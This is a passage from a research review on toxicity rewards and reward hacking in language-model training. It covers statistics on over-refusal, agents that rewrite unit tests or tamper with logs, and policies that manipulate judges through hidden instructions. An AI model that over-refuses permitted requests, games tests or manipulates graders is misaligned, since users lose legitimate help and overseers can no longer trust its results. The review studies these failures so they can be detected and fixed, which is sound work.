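Raters should see the prompt with the reply and answer two separate questions, one about toxicity and one about usefulness. A single question about which reply is better would leave each rater to decide how much an insult matters compared with a refusal. The trainer should publish the raters' instructions with the results, and those instructions should specify how to treat refusals. Judgments of toxicity vary a lot between groups, so the mix of raters matters, and results for each group are more informative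 than one average.

Hiding the names of the policies isn't always enough to keep the ratings blind. If one policy answers half of the prompts with the same sentence, a rater who sees a hundred of its replies will soon recognise the policy. Mixing the replies and giving each rater only a few from each policy reduces this problem. But each rater may then find the stock sentence reasonable, because its main fault is how often it appears, so the comparison also needs an automatic measure of repetition.

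Welbl and colleagues oversampled replies with high toxicity scores, which makes good use of a small budget when toxic replies are rare. But the sample also needs random replies to catch stock phrases and veiled contempt.

### Length, diversity, evasion and dialect

Longer replies have more room for both insults and useful content, so a difference in length can affect ratings of both toxicity and usefulness. All policies should have the same length limit, and the trainer should report how often each one reaches it. Repeating the comparison on replies of similar length also helps. If one policy's lead in usefulness then disappears, the lead probably came from its longer replies.

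The comparison also depends on how toxicity scores are summarised. A toxicity rate counts replies above a cut-off, usually 0.5. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) calls this cut-off subjective and therefore prefers average toxicity. If training moves every reply from 0.55 to 0.45, the toxicity rate falls from 100% to zero, although the average falls by only 0.10. However, a few very toxic replies barely change the average. The trainer can report both measures, along with the expected maximum toxicity over the same number of samples for every policy.

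Researchers usually measure diversity by dividing the number of distinct word sequences by the length of the text. Troshin and colleagues use a measure of this kind. Such a measure detects a stock phrase only if the trainer pools replies to different prompts. Suppose a policy answers 500 prompts with the same twelve-word sentence, which has no repeated word pair. Each reply scores perfectly on its own, because all eleven of its word pairs are distinct. The pooled replies contain 5,500 word pairs, of which only eleven, or 0.2%, are distinct.

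The comparison should report the rate of evasive replies separately for harmful prompts, where a refusal is often right, and harmless ones, where it is a failure. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* makes this separation and notes that refusals on toxic prompts measure refusal behaviour, not whether the replies are safe. For harmless prompts, Lee and colleagues used the 250 safe prompts of XSTest and 1,319 prompts from OR-Bench-Hard, two benchmarks for over-refusal. An automatic refusal detector may miss a stock phrase or a change of subject, so raters should also mark whether each reply answers the prompt.

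To measure harm to African American English (AAE), the trainer can use matched pairs like the tweets in the study by Xu, Pathak and colleagues. The policy's average loss per token on each version, before and after training, shows whether the gap has widened:

change in gap = (AAE loss − other loss) after training − (AAE loss − other loss) before training

Expressed this way, the perplexity gap in that study grew from 1.1 to about 6.0 nats per token with the strongest steering. The average loss over all text could hide much of this increase if few of the test texts are in African American English. A policy can also predict text in a dialect well and still give its speakers worse answers, so some of the test prompts should be in African American English too.

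### A small comparison of toxicity rewards

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, compared ranking replies for DPO with a RoBERTa toxicity classifier, which reads the text, and with a linear probe, which reads the model's internal activations. They wanted to know whether a probe would still detect toxicity after a model had been trained against it, because the training might teach the model to produce toxic replies that the probe misses.

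All three policies started from the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 without instruction tuning, because the instruction-tuned version hardly ever produced toxic replies. The model wrote five candidate replies to each of 10,000 prompts, which asked it to respond to toxic comments from the Civil Comments data. The candidate scored least toxic became the chosen reply, and the one scored most toxic became the rejected reply. With β set to 0.1, one policy was trained on the classifier's rankings, one on the rankings of a single probe, and one on the average of ten probes.

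The researchers trained each probe on the model's activations from 500 replies, averaged over the tokens of each reply. They tried every layer and used the twentieth, where the probe worked best. The labels came from the RoBERTa classifier, and a score of 0.5 or above counted as toxic.

Before training, 23% of the model's replies to held-out toxic prompts were toxic by the same classifier. The table shows the results after DPO. The AUCs measure how well the probes rank toxic replies above harmless ones. The held-out probes were trained on separate data and were not used to train the policy, while the retrained probes were trained on the trained policy's activations.

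| Pairs ranked by | Toxic replies | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes | Perplexity, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 | 37.18 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 | 37.03 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 | 36.91 |

All three policies produced fewer toxic replies than the original model. Toxicity was easier to detect inside the two policies trained on probes than inside the one trained on the text classifier. The probes used for training also kept AUCs of 0.977 and 0.987. Wehner and Fritz had expected a probe to become less reliable after a policy was trained against it. They suggest that DPO may preserve the features a probe uses, because the policy has to distinguish the chosen replies from the rejected ones.

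They also fine-tuned the model directly on toxic comments, with and without a probe-based penalty. This raised the toxicity rate from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it. The probes gave no clear advantage in detection here.

The paper concludes that retraining a probe restores its accuracy, which fits the fine-tuning results better than the DPO results. After DPO with the classifier, the retrained probes did worse than the held-out probes, possibly because the trained policy produced few toxic examples for them to learn from. If they were again trained on 500 replies, only about 55 would have been toxic.

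### Is 11% better than 14%?

Wehner and Fritz calculate that the probe policies produced 27% to 36% more toxic replies than the classifier policy. With only 100 test prompts, that is a difference of three or four replies. They acknowledge that their results are noisy and come from a single seed.

For 11 toxic replies in 100 against 14 in 100, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.11 × 0.89/100 + 0.14 × 0.86/100) = 0.047

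The difference of 0.03 is therefore only 0.64 standard errors. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.06 to +0.12, so the data are consistent with a clear advantage for the classifier, no difference, or a moderate advantage for the probe.

This calculation treats the two sets of replies as independent, although the policies apparently answered the same prompts. A paired test, which counts only the prompts where the two policies differ, would be more sensitive, but no pairing of the results could make the difference significant. The evidence for a difference would be strongest if every prompt with a toxic reply from the classifier policy also got one from the probe policy, leaving three prompts where only the probe policy was toxic. Even then, if each policy were equally likely to be the toxic one, all three prompts would go the same way a quarter of the time.

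The fall from the original 23% is more convincing. If we treat the samples as independent, the classifier policy's fall to 11% is significant at the 5% level (p = 0.02), while the falls to 14% and 15% are not (p = 0.10 and 0.15). A paired test could well give stronger results, but it would require the verdicts for each prompt.

The standard formula gives the number of prompts per policy needed to detect a true difference between 11% and 14%, with an 80% chance of success and a 5% significance level:

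n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.11 × 0.89 + 0.14 × 0.86) / 0.03² ≈ 1,900

Detecting the difference between 14% and 15% would take about 19,500 prompts. Comparing all three policies in pairs requires a correction for making three tests, which raises the 1,900 to about 2,500. Giving both policies in a comparison the same prompts can reduce the number. If their replies received different verdicts on only 10% of the prompts, about 870 prompts would be enough. Sampling several replies per prompt helps less than adding prompts, because replies to the same prompt tend to be similar.

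Larger differences need far fewer prompts. About 200 per policy are enough to distinguish 10% from 20%, and getting human ratings for that many is more realistic. Studies that aren't very small can still be inconclusive. Abahana found reward hacking in 14.5% of 256 comparisons with ordinary PPO and in 10.9% with a penalty for uncertain rewards, but the confidence interval for the reduction included zero.

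More prompts can't make up for having only one seed. With 1,900 prompts, a trainer could be fairly sure that two particular models differ, but not that the two rewards would usually produce such a difference. Suppose the toxicity rates of runs with the same reward have a standard deviation of two percentage points. Detecting a three-point difference between two rewards would then take about seven runs of each, or a few more because the standard deviation has to be estimated. Wehner and Fritz's results suggest that figures can easily shift by two points. They report 38% in one place and 40% in another for fine-tuning without a penalty, and 35% and 37% for ten probes at apparently the same settings.

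The same RoBERTa classifier ranked the pairs, labelled the replies for the probes and judged the results. This favours the policy trained on it directly, because the probes are imperfect copies of it. The classifier policy could therefore have scored 11% instead of 14% even if readers had found the two policies' replies equally toxic. The paper also reports no KL divergences, so the policies may have moved different distances from the starting model. It includes no human ratings, refusal rates or losses by dialect. Perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed close to 37, but that wouldn't reveal a habit of evasive replies.

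The differences in AUC are larger than those in toxicity, but they may also be unreliable. If they were computed from the same 100 replies, the classifier policy's AUC depends on about 11 toxic replies. By a standard approximation, its AUC of 0.770 would then have a standard error of about 0.09. The difference from the single-probe policy's AUC of 0.926 would be about 1.6 standard errors, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

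### The nearest study of all three rewards

No published study appears to train a toxicity-classifier policy, a preference-model policy and a combined policy under equal conditions and compare them at matched KL. Wehner and Fritz's comparison has neither a preference model nor a combined reward. Ball and Haupt come closest. They trained four models on a safety classifier alone, a preference model alone and the sum of the two, using GRPO with the same prompts.

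But their purpose was different. They assume that a safety filter, here Llama Guard 2, checks every reply before the user sees it and replaces those it classifies as unsafe. Such a filter makes most of its mistakes on borderline replies, so their classifier reward is |t − 0.5|, where t is the filter's probability that the reply is unsafe. A clearly harmful reply with t = 0.98 earns 0.48, the same as a clearly safe one with t = 0.02, because the filter will block the harmful reply.

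The training set had 7,880 prompts, about half of them jailbreak attempts, and replies could be up to 96 tokens long. The preference model was Skywork-Reward-V2, with 8 billion parameters. After filtering, GPT-4.1 rated each reply's helpfulness from 1 to 4 and its harmfulness from 0 to 3. A blocked reply received the lowest score on both scales. Each cell in the table gives helpfulness first and harmfulness second.

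| Model | Before training | Classifier | Preference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.13, 0.27 | 1.40, 0.01 | 2.38, 0.15 | 2.26, 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.72, 0.19 | 2.75, 0.03 | 2.76, 0.03 | 2.75, 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.63, 0.07 | 2.67, 0.01 | 2.65, 0.11 | 2.66, 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.77, 0.14 | 2.80, 0.05 | 2.79, 0.05 | 2.71, 0.03 |

No reward was best for every model. When trained on the classifier alone, the smallest model learned to refuse almost everything, which explains its near-zero harmfulness. Adding the preference score prevented this. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the three rewards gave nearly identical results. For Gemma, both rewards that included the classifier led to significantly less harm than the preference model alone. For the largest model, training on the sum of the two scores made responses significantly less helpful than training on the preference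 model alone, and not significantly less harmful.

The averages also hide differences between kinds of prompt. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on the classifier raised helpfulness by 0.06 on harmless prompts but lowered it by 0.18 on harmful ones. Some of that drop may come from appropriate refusals.

The choice of judge also affected the results. When Ball and Haupt replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the classifier reward's effect on helpfulness fell from +0.03 to −0.24 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from +0.04 to −0.20 for Gemma, but it remained positive for the largest model. The second judge rated only the policies trained on the classifier alone, so its ratings can't show which of the three rewards is best.

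One of the further tests used IBM's Granite-Guardian-HAP, a classifier of toxicity in the narrower sense with only 125 million parameters. When it served as both the sole reward and the filter, the 7-billion-parameter model's harmfulness fell from 0.50 to 0.14 and its helpfulness from 3.02 to 2.71. Llama Guard 2 had reduced harmfulness without reducing helpfulness, at least according to GPT-4.1. The choice of classifier can therefore matter as much as the choice between kinds of reward.

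Each result comes from a single training run, and the study doesn't match the policies' KL divergences. The sum also weights two scores equally even though their scales differ. Most of the set-up would still carry over to a comparison of toxicity rewards. The main changes would be to reward low toxicity instead of distance from 0.5, judge the replies before any filter removes them, save checkpoints at several KL divergences, and repeat every run with more seeds.

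## Telling reward hacking from other training failures

When a policy's reward rises while its replies seem to get worse, the policy may be exploiting the reward. Alternatively, the judge rating the replies may be wrong, training may have become unstable, or the policy may never have sampled a better reply. The right fix depends on the cause, and replacing the toxicity classifier helps only if the old one was at fault.

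### What makes a reward hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁(π) be a policy's average reward under the proxy and J₂(π) its average under the true reward. The two rewards are hackable if the set of possible policies contains some π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers true quality. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

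The paper's example is a robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning the attic earns more than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. A reward for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot must follow a fixed plan, but becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 and is worth 1. Cleaning the attic and the kitchen with probability 0.9, and nothing otherwise, earns 0.9 on average but is worth 1.8.

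Skalse and colleagues proved that this holds in general. If policies can choose actions with any probabilities, as language models do, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. A classifier that puts all replies in the right order is therefore still hackable if the gaps between its scores are wrong. Considering only policies with a high proxy reward doesn't change the result. In practice, every toxicity classifier, preference model and combined reward is hackable.

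For this reason, we can't tell from the definition whether a particular model has hacked its reward. In the four-reply example, the classifier is hackable however strong the optimisation, but the policy becomes worse than the reference model only when optimisation is strong. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward doesn't guarantee hacking. For example, a reward counts as hackable if some elaborate behaviour would be very good but receive little reward, even though training is unlikely to find it.

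### How far quality has to fall

Judging whether a single model has hacked its reward requires a baseline. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a base policy, which for a language model is usually the model before reward training. They require the proxy to correlate with true reward on the base policy's behaviour, which excludes proxies that were never reasonable. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting lower true reward than the base policy did.

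In the four-reply example, the classifier's scores have a correlation of 0.85 with true quality under the reference model, so the classifier is a reasonable proxy. The policy at β = 0.02 has hacked its reward, because its quality of 0.36 is below the reference model's 0.54. The policy at β = 0.1 hasn't, although its quality is slightly below the peak of 0.74. This fits the view of Laidlaw and colleagues, who wouldn't necessarily call mediocre output reward hacking. Liu and colleagues describe the problem more broadly, as high predicted reward without correspondingly high true utility, which could include the policy at β = 0.1.

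Many experiments instead track how scores change during training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) pairs each reward model with an external benchmark and treats a rising reward with a falling benchmark score as the sign of reward hacking. For story writing, the reward comes from a model of readers' preferences, and the checkpoints are scored on a separate creative-writing benchmark. This test can give a warning long before quality drops below its starting level, but it depends on the benchmark being a good measure of what people want.

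### Whether avoiding a topic counts

Researchers disagree about whether a policy that becomes less toxic by avoiding subjects is reward hacking. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) lists "overly cautious responses" among its examples of hacking. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of models that also process images, likewise treats over-refusal as exploiting an asymmetric reward. If a harmful answer loses 5 points and an unnecessary refusal loses 1, for example, refusing gives a higher expected reward whenever the chance that an answer would be harmful is above one in six. But a designer who chose those penalties deliberately might say that the policy is doing what the reward was designed to encourage.

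Avoidance can also be a side effect, when refusals spread from harmful prompts to similar harmless ones where refusing doesn't earn a higher reward. A trainer can often tell these explanations apart by writing a good answer to a harmless prompt that the policy avoids, then scoring both that answer and the policy's reply with the training reward. If the evasive reply scores higher but people prefer the written answer, the policy has probably learned to exploit the reward. If the evasive reply scores higher and people who know the designers' aims also prefer it, the avoidance was intended. If the written answer scores higher, the avoidance has some other cause, since it doesn't increase the reward on that prompt.

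The result depends on whose preferences count, since Anthropic's evasive assistant suited the crowdworkers but not Anthropic. It also depends on the request. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* labels one reply overly cautious because it declines to advise on self-harm and lists healthy ways of coping. That reply would be sensible if the user were in danger, but would make no sense if they had asked how to kill a frozen computer program.

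The trainer should also check whether the reference model already avoided the topic. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* compared models before and after reinforcement learning to check for existing failures. In several settings, failures were more common among the outputs whose reward had risen than among all outputs, which suggests that reinforcement learning encouraged the failures and didn't just leave old ones in place.

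### Sorting changes between checkpoints

Abahana proposes classifying what happens during training by how the scores for replies to the same prompt change between two checkpoints. He used policies about the size of GPT-2 and 64 prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. At successive checkpoints, a learned reward model scored each reply, and the Claude and GPT judges mentioned earlier rated its helpfulness from 1 to 10.

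| Category | Learned reward | Claude's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Stable alignment | Rises | Rises |
| Reward hacking | Rises | Falls |
| Optimization collapse | Falls | Falls |
| Proxy under-alignment | Falls | Rises |
| Conservative stagnation | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Evaluator gaming | Any change | Moves in the opposite direction to GPT's |

A transition can be classed as "evaluator gaming" and also fall into another category. Evaluator gaming measures disagreement between the two judges. The name is misleading because the policies never trained on either judge's ratings and so had no incentive to game them. A transition counts as "mixed or ambiguous" if only one of the two main scores changes.

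In one example of reward hacking, an early reply about tax software mentioned the real products TurboTax and H&R Block. A later checkpoint recommended "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The learned reward rose from −0.375 to −0.198, while Claude's rating fell from 6 to 2 and GPT's from 7 to 4.

Across all settings, 127 of 1,920 transitions for individual prompts counted as reward hacking. The rate was highest, at 37 of 256 (14.45%), for "aggressive" PPO, which has no KL penalty. It was zero for DPO and the supervised reference models, but none of those 512 transitions changed both scores, so the zero rate is not evidence that DPO is safer.

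Abahana also tested a penalty for uncertain rewards. The reward model scores each reply four times, each time with a random tenth of the units in its final part switched off. If r is the reply's score and u the standard deviation of the four scores, the policy receives

(r − λu) / 1.554

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and 1.554 is a constant that calibrates the reward model. For example, a reply with r = 1.0 and u = 0.4 normally beats one with r = 0.9 and u = 0.1. At λ = 0.5, their rewards are 0.51 and 0.55, so the more certain reply wins.

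With the penalty, reward hacking fell to 11.3% at λ = 0.1 and 10.9% at λ = 0.5. These drops amount to eight and nine transitions out of 256, small enough to be due to chance. The penalty also didn't make a rise in reward more trustworthy. Among transitions where the reward rose and Claude's rating changed, the rating fell in 37 of 63 cases without the penalty and 28 of 47 with the stronger penalty, about 60% in both. The stronger penalty mainly reduced the number of transitions in which both scores changed.

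Chance could explain many of the 127 transitions labelled as reward hacking. If the reward and Claude's rating had moved independently, we would still expect about 115 of them. There were also 122 cases of the opposite pattern, proxy under-alignment, and about 100 each of stable alignment and collapse. Each judge rated each reply only once, so a one-point change may be noise. Counting only changes of at least 0.2 reduces the number of reward-hacking cases to 86.

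Averages over all prompts can hide failures. If replies improve on 50 prompts and become much worse on 14, the average may still rise. In 3 of 12 settings, Abahana found reward hacking on individual prompts but none in the checkpoint averages. But one of the three had only a single such case among 128 transitions, and noisy ratings will produce some apparent cases in almost any run. A trainer who looks at individual prompts should rate the suspicious replies again before concluding that the policy has hacked its reward.

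The study also used a logistic regression to predict reward hacking from measurements at the earlier checkpoint. The regression caught 79% of cases in the test data, but only 17% of its warnings were correct. The strongest predictor was a high earlier rating from Claude, and a low earlier reward also increased the predicted risk. Chance alone would produce this pattern, because unusually high scores tend to fall at the next measurement and unusually low ones tend to rise. The test data also shared prompts and training runs with the data used to fit the regression.

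The paper is a single-author preprint with no repeated training runs and no human judges. Its categories are useful for organising an investigation, but the rates it reports are weak evidence of how often reward hacking occurs or how well the penalty works. Helpfulness ratings alone also can't show whether a reply became less toxic or whether a refusal was appropriate.

### Working back from behaviour to reward

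Another approach is to work out what reward would explain the policy's behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. The π⋆ formula can be rearranged for this purpose:

r(y) = β log[π⋆(y) / π₀(y)] + β log Z

In the four-reply example, training on the classifier at β = 0.1 raises the probability of the civil answer from 0.50 to 0.660 and that of the stock phrase from 0.05 to 0.162. The natural logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are 0.28 for the civil answer and 1.18 for the stock phrase. Multiplying their difference by β gives 0.09, which is how much higher the classifier scored the stock phrase than the civil answer.

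Several rewards can explain the same behaviour. As with preference scores, the zero point is arbitrary, and an auditor who doesn't know β can't recover the reward's scale either. Assuming β = 0.2 would give the stock phrase a lead of 0.18, which fits the policy equally well. It is harder still to identify which features the reward favours. The stock phrase is short and polite and doesn't mention the topic, so a reward for any of these features could explain its lead. To tell these explanations apart, the auditor needs replies that have some of these features but not others, such as a long, polite reply that avoids the topic.

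Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, applied the idea to two Pythia models, with 70 and 410 million parameters, which they had trained with PPO to be less toxic. To recover the reward, they added a linear layer to the original language model and trained it to score non-toxic text above toxic text. If x is the score of the non-toxic text minus that of the toxic text, the loss is −x when x is positive and −2x when it is negative, so a wrong ranking counts twice as much as a correct one by the same margin.

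They first tested the method on 500 sentences of the form "The {entity} is {adjective}", half with toxic adjectives. The policy's non-toxic outputs served as good examples and the original model's toxic outputs as bad ones. The recovered reward had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.90. In the main experiment, recovered rewards classified held-out comments from Jigsaw's data with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one.

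The researchers then trained new policies on the recovered rewards. The table shows the share of toxic output on RealToxicityPrompts.

| Model | Before training | Original reward | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| Pythia 410M | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

For the smaller model, the recovered reward worked about as well as the original. The larger model is a weak test, because even the original reward hardly reduced its toxicity.

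The main experiment also doesn't establish how much the recovered reward reveals about the policy. The paper doesn't make clear whether the experiment's examples came from the policy or directly from Jigsaw's labelled comments. If they came from the comments, the method mostly learned what Jigsaw's raters considered toxic. In either case, comparing toxic with non-toxic text can't show whether the policy learned to avoid a topic. The recovered reward also scores a reply without its prompt, so it can't distinguish an evasive reply from a relevant one.

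Joselowitz and colleagues found ambiguity in the rewards they recovered. They ran 60 rounds of training for the smaller model and saved a reward model after each. Eight of these classified comments about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic text while others mainly rewarded harmless text. The researchers consider this variety useful because a trainer can choose the version that suits the task. But it also means an auditor can't identify the reward the policy learned from by classification accuracy alone.

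A follow-up, *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025), estimates a probability distribution over possible rewards. A wide distribution shows that many rewards still fit the behaviour, and more pairs of replies should narrow it. The paper also suggests inserting irrelevant keywords as a test. A sound reward estimate should become less certain about such text, while one that relies on a shortcut may become overconfident. The reward again scores each reply without its prompt. Even a narrow distribution doesn't prove that the estimate is right, because if every stock phrase in the data is also polite, more of the same data can't show whether the phrase or the politeness earned the reward.

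### Separating the exploited part of a reward

In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) include the prompt and try to split the recovered reward into a part that reflects the designers' aim and a part that the policy exploits.

1. For each prompt, a reward model sees one reply from the trained policy and four from the original model, and learns to identify the trained policy's reply by giving it the highest score. The probability of choosing a reply is proportional to the exponential of its score, so a score of 2 against four scores of 0 means a probability of 65%.
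2. A sparse autoencoder, a network that represents data as a combination of a few features from a large set, breaks each score down into contributions from separate features.
3. The researchers collect examples of hacked replies and look for features that contribute unusually much to their scores. If a refusal phrase adds 0.9 to the score of hacked replies on average, but typically adds 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, it is 2.3 standard deviations above normal. The cut-off is 2, so the method counts this feature as exploited.

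The team tested the first step with five known reward models and Llama-2-7B. The recovered rewards ranked replies much as the originals did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89. GPT-4 preferred policies trained on the recovered rewards to those trained on the originals in 46% to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference.

For an overcautious policy trained on harmlessness, the method found 19 exploited features. GPT-4o labelled seven as refusal templates, seven as hedging and five as safety phrases. The exploited part of the reward also detected hacked replies fairly well, with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.91 in three kinds of test, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the original reward. The abstract claims a precision above 90%, but the reported areas under the precision-recall curve are 0.78 to 0.84, so precision can exceed 90% only at some cut-offs.

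Beigi and colleagues then tried four repairs. Three continue reinforcement learning, either on the clean part of the reward alone, with the exploited part subtracted as a penalty, or with a limit on the exploited part's average. The fourth takes the least compute and needs no further reinforcement learning. It samples 16 replies per prompt, keeps the one that scores best with the exploited part subtracted, and fine-tunes the policy on the kept replies.

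| Policy | Refusals on harmless prompts | Refusals on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| PPO on the original reward | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 18.2% | 88.2% |
| Clean part only | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Exploited part subtracted | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| Exploited part limited | 8.8% | 90.9% |
| Fine-tuning on selected replies | 11.5% | 90.2% |

All four repairs reduced unnecessary refusals by at least half without reducing appropriate ones. This is better evidence than a lower refusal rate alone, because a policy that simply refused less would also have answered more harmful requests.

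The method needs roughly 100 to 500 hacked examples, so someone must first decide what counts as hacking. A team that considers cautious refusals appropriate would supply different examples and might find different features. The method also attributes every change in behaviour to a reward. If refusals spread to harmless prompts as a side effect of training, the recovered reward will favour refusals there, whether or not the original reward did. A trainer who still has the original reward can compare the two on those prompts. If only the recovered reward favours refusing, the problem probably comes from the training process.

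### From symptom to cause

Sometimes the policy has never tried the behaviour the designers want. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained models on small grid games with a visible reward and a hidden safety measure. The visible reward rose while safety stagnated or fell. The paper traces this to the models' initial competence, which let them settle on a locally rewarding strategy before they discovered the safe one. In toxicity training, the passable brush-off described earlier is one such strategy. If the reward already scores a good answer above the brush-off, adding good answers to the initial training data is likely to help more than replacing the classifier.

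These causes can occur together, so the checks in the table narrow down the candidates but don't always identify a single cause. For each check, the trainer should use the same prompts for the policy and the reference model.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises, held-out judge's score falls | Reward hacking, or an error by the judge | Ask people to rate the affected replies without knowing which policy wrote them |
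| Reward and judge's score both fall | Unstable training, or too large a learning rate | Repeat the run with a new seed, then with smaller updates |
| Reward rises, quality stays the same | The policy never tries better replies, or the reward doesn't recognise them | Score a good answer with the training reward |
| Policy avoids harmless topics | The reward favours avoidance, refusals have spread from harmful prompts, or the reference model already avoided them | Score an evasive reply and a good answer to the same prompt, and measure avoidance in the reference model |
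| Some replies still get high toxicity scores | Remaining toxicity, or false positives | Have people rate the highest-scoring replies |
| Two judges move in opposite directions | Noise, or different standards | Have both judges rate the same replies several times |

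## How far the toxicity results carry over to other reward hacking

Much of the recent research on reward hacking concerns agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out long tasks such as repairing software. An agent that has to make a program pass its tests may rewrite the tests instead. That seems a long way from a chatbot with a stock phrase, and whether toxicity experiments help to explain it depends on which of three claims they are meant to support:

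- Proxies have errors, so some bad outputs score well.
- Optimisation finds these errors and makes such outputs more common.
- Finding the errors changes how the model behaves in other tasks.

Toxicity research provides strong evidence that proxies have errors and several examples of optimisation exploiting them, but almost no evidence about how models behave in other tasks.

### One structure, many proxies

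The main argument for carrying the results over is that a toxicity score, like many other measures used in training, is a proxy. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and passing unit tests as a proxy for working code. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues more formally that every evaluator reduces the many qualities of an output to a simple score, so very different outputs can score the same. A flawed evaluator might give a valid proof and a fabricated argument equal marks, much as a toxicity classifier does with a careful answer and an empty pleasantry.

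The formula for the best policy applies to any reward. Suppose that on a hard programming task, a model writes a correct program 1% of the time, a program that just prints the answers the tests expect 4% of the time, and a program that fails the tests 95% of the time. The reward is 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the weight of both kinds of passing program by exp(10), or about 22,000. The best policy then passes the tests 99.9% of the time, but 80% of its programs are cheats, because cheats started out four times as common as correct programs and both earn the same reward.

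The methods for studying errors, including held-out judges, repeated runs and comparisons at matched KL, carry over to other reward hacking much better than the errors themselves. The errors are specific to toxicity classifiers, so knowing that these classifiers overreact to the word "gay" doesn't help someone writing unit tests.

The comparison also doesn't require the model to intend anything. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, discusses agents that find unintended solutions to evaluation tasks, and argues that a measurement's validity depends on whether the solution violates the evaluator's intent, not on what the model intended. By that standard, earning a perfect toxicity score with a stock phrase is the same kind of failure as rewriting a test.

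### A target that people can check

Toxicity is also a practical test case because a reader can judge a short reply in seconds, while an expert can take much longer to check whether a large change to a program solves the problem. Gao and colleagues traced their curves with a gold model in place of people, but a toxicity experiment could use human raters throughout. Rating 300 replies from each of ten checkpoints, with three raters per reply and ten seconds per rating, would take 25 hours of rater time. The small models common in this research also take little compute to train repeatedly.

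The raters would also have to judge usefulness, and the resulting curve would still depend on who they are. But it would show directly where human judgments and the proxy diverge, and researchers could then use it to test early stopping or a better classifier. For long programming tasks, researchers often have to rely on another automatic check instead of human raters, and that check may make the same errors as the first.

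### What text alone can't do

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* distinguishes four levels of reward hacking by what the policy exploits. At the lowest level, the policy exploits surface features such as length or politeness. At the second, it skips the actual work, for example by making up reasoning that leads to a correct answer. At the third, it manipulates the judge, and at the fourth, it interferes with the tests, logs or tools that the judge uses to evaluate the work.

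Stock phrases and avoided words belong to the lowest level. A policy in toxicity training only returns text, so it can't edit the classifier or hide a log file. It might still manipulate a classifier that is itself a language model, because the classifier may follow instructions hidden in the reply. A RoBERTa classifier doesn't follow instructions, although unusual strings of tokens may fool it. Toxicity experiments with newer classifiers that follow instructions could therefore cover some manipulation of judges, but not tampering with the training environment.

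The small size of the models is another reason for caution. Faal and colleagues used a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, while Rogero argues that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many attempts to use reinforcement learning to get much larger models to cheat at programming. Even these models, mostly Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers explicitly prompted them to look for exploits.

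GPT-2, by contrast, easily learned to repeat fragments of words when it had no KL penalty. One likely reason is that a policy produces some exploits far more often than others, which gives PPO more chances to reinforce them. Over 100,000 training samples, a stock phrase that makes up 5% of replies appears about 5,000 times, while an exploit that the model tries once in a million attempts has about a 10% chance of appearing at all. How quickly a policy finds a stock phrase is therefore a poor guide to how soon an agent will find a way to tamper with its tests. A larger model may also find an exploit that a small model missed, if it tries that exploit more often.

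### A habit or knowledge of the scorer

A policy can exploit a scorer without representing it internally. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right rather than look for the coin. A policy trained against a toxicity classifier may likewise learn to write blandly because bland replies earned more reward, without representing the classifier.

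Training against a toxicity measure might teach a model a habit of writing blandly, which has no obvious consequences for programming, or a general tendency to work out what a grader rewards, which could affect any graded task. Researchers have searched detoxified models for toxic neurons and directions, but those searches don't show whether the models represent the toxicity scorer.

Researchers could test whether a detoxified policy acts on beliefs about its scorer by training two copies of it on contrasting documents. One set would claim that the scorer penalises exclamation marks, and the other that it rewards them. If the copies then used exclamation marks differently, they might be acting on those beliefs. The documents could also change punctuation directly, so researchers should train the reference model on the same documents as a control. The test would need a model large enough to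 absorb such claims and apply them, which the smallest GPT-2 probably isn't.

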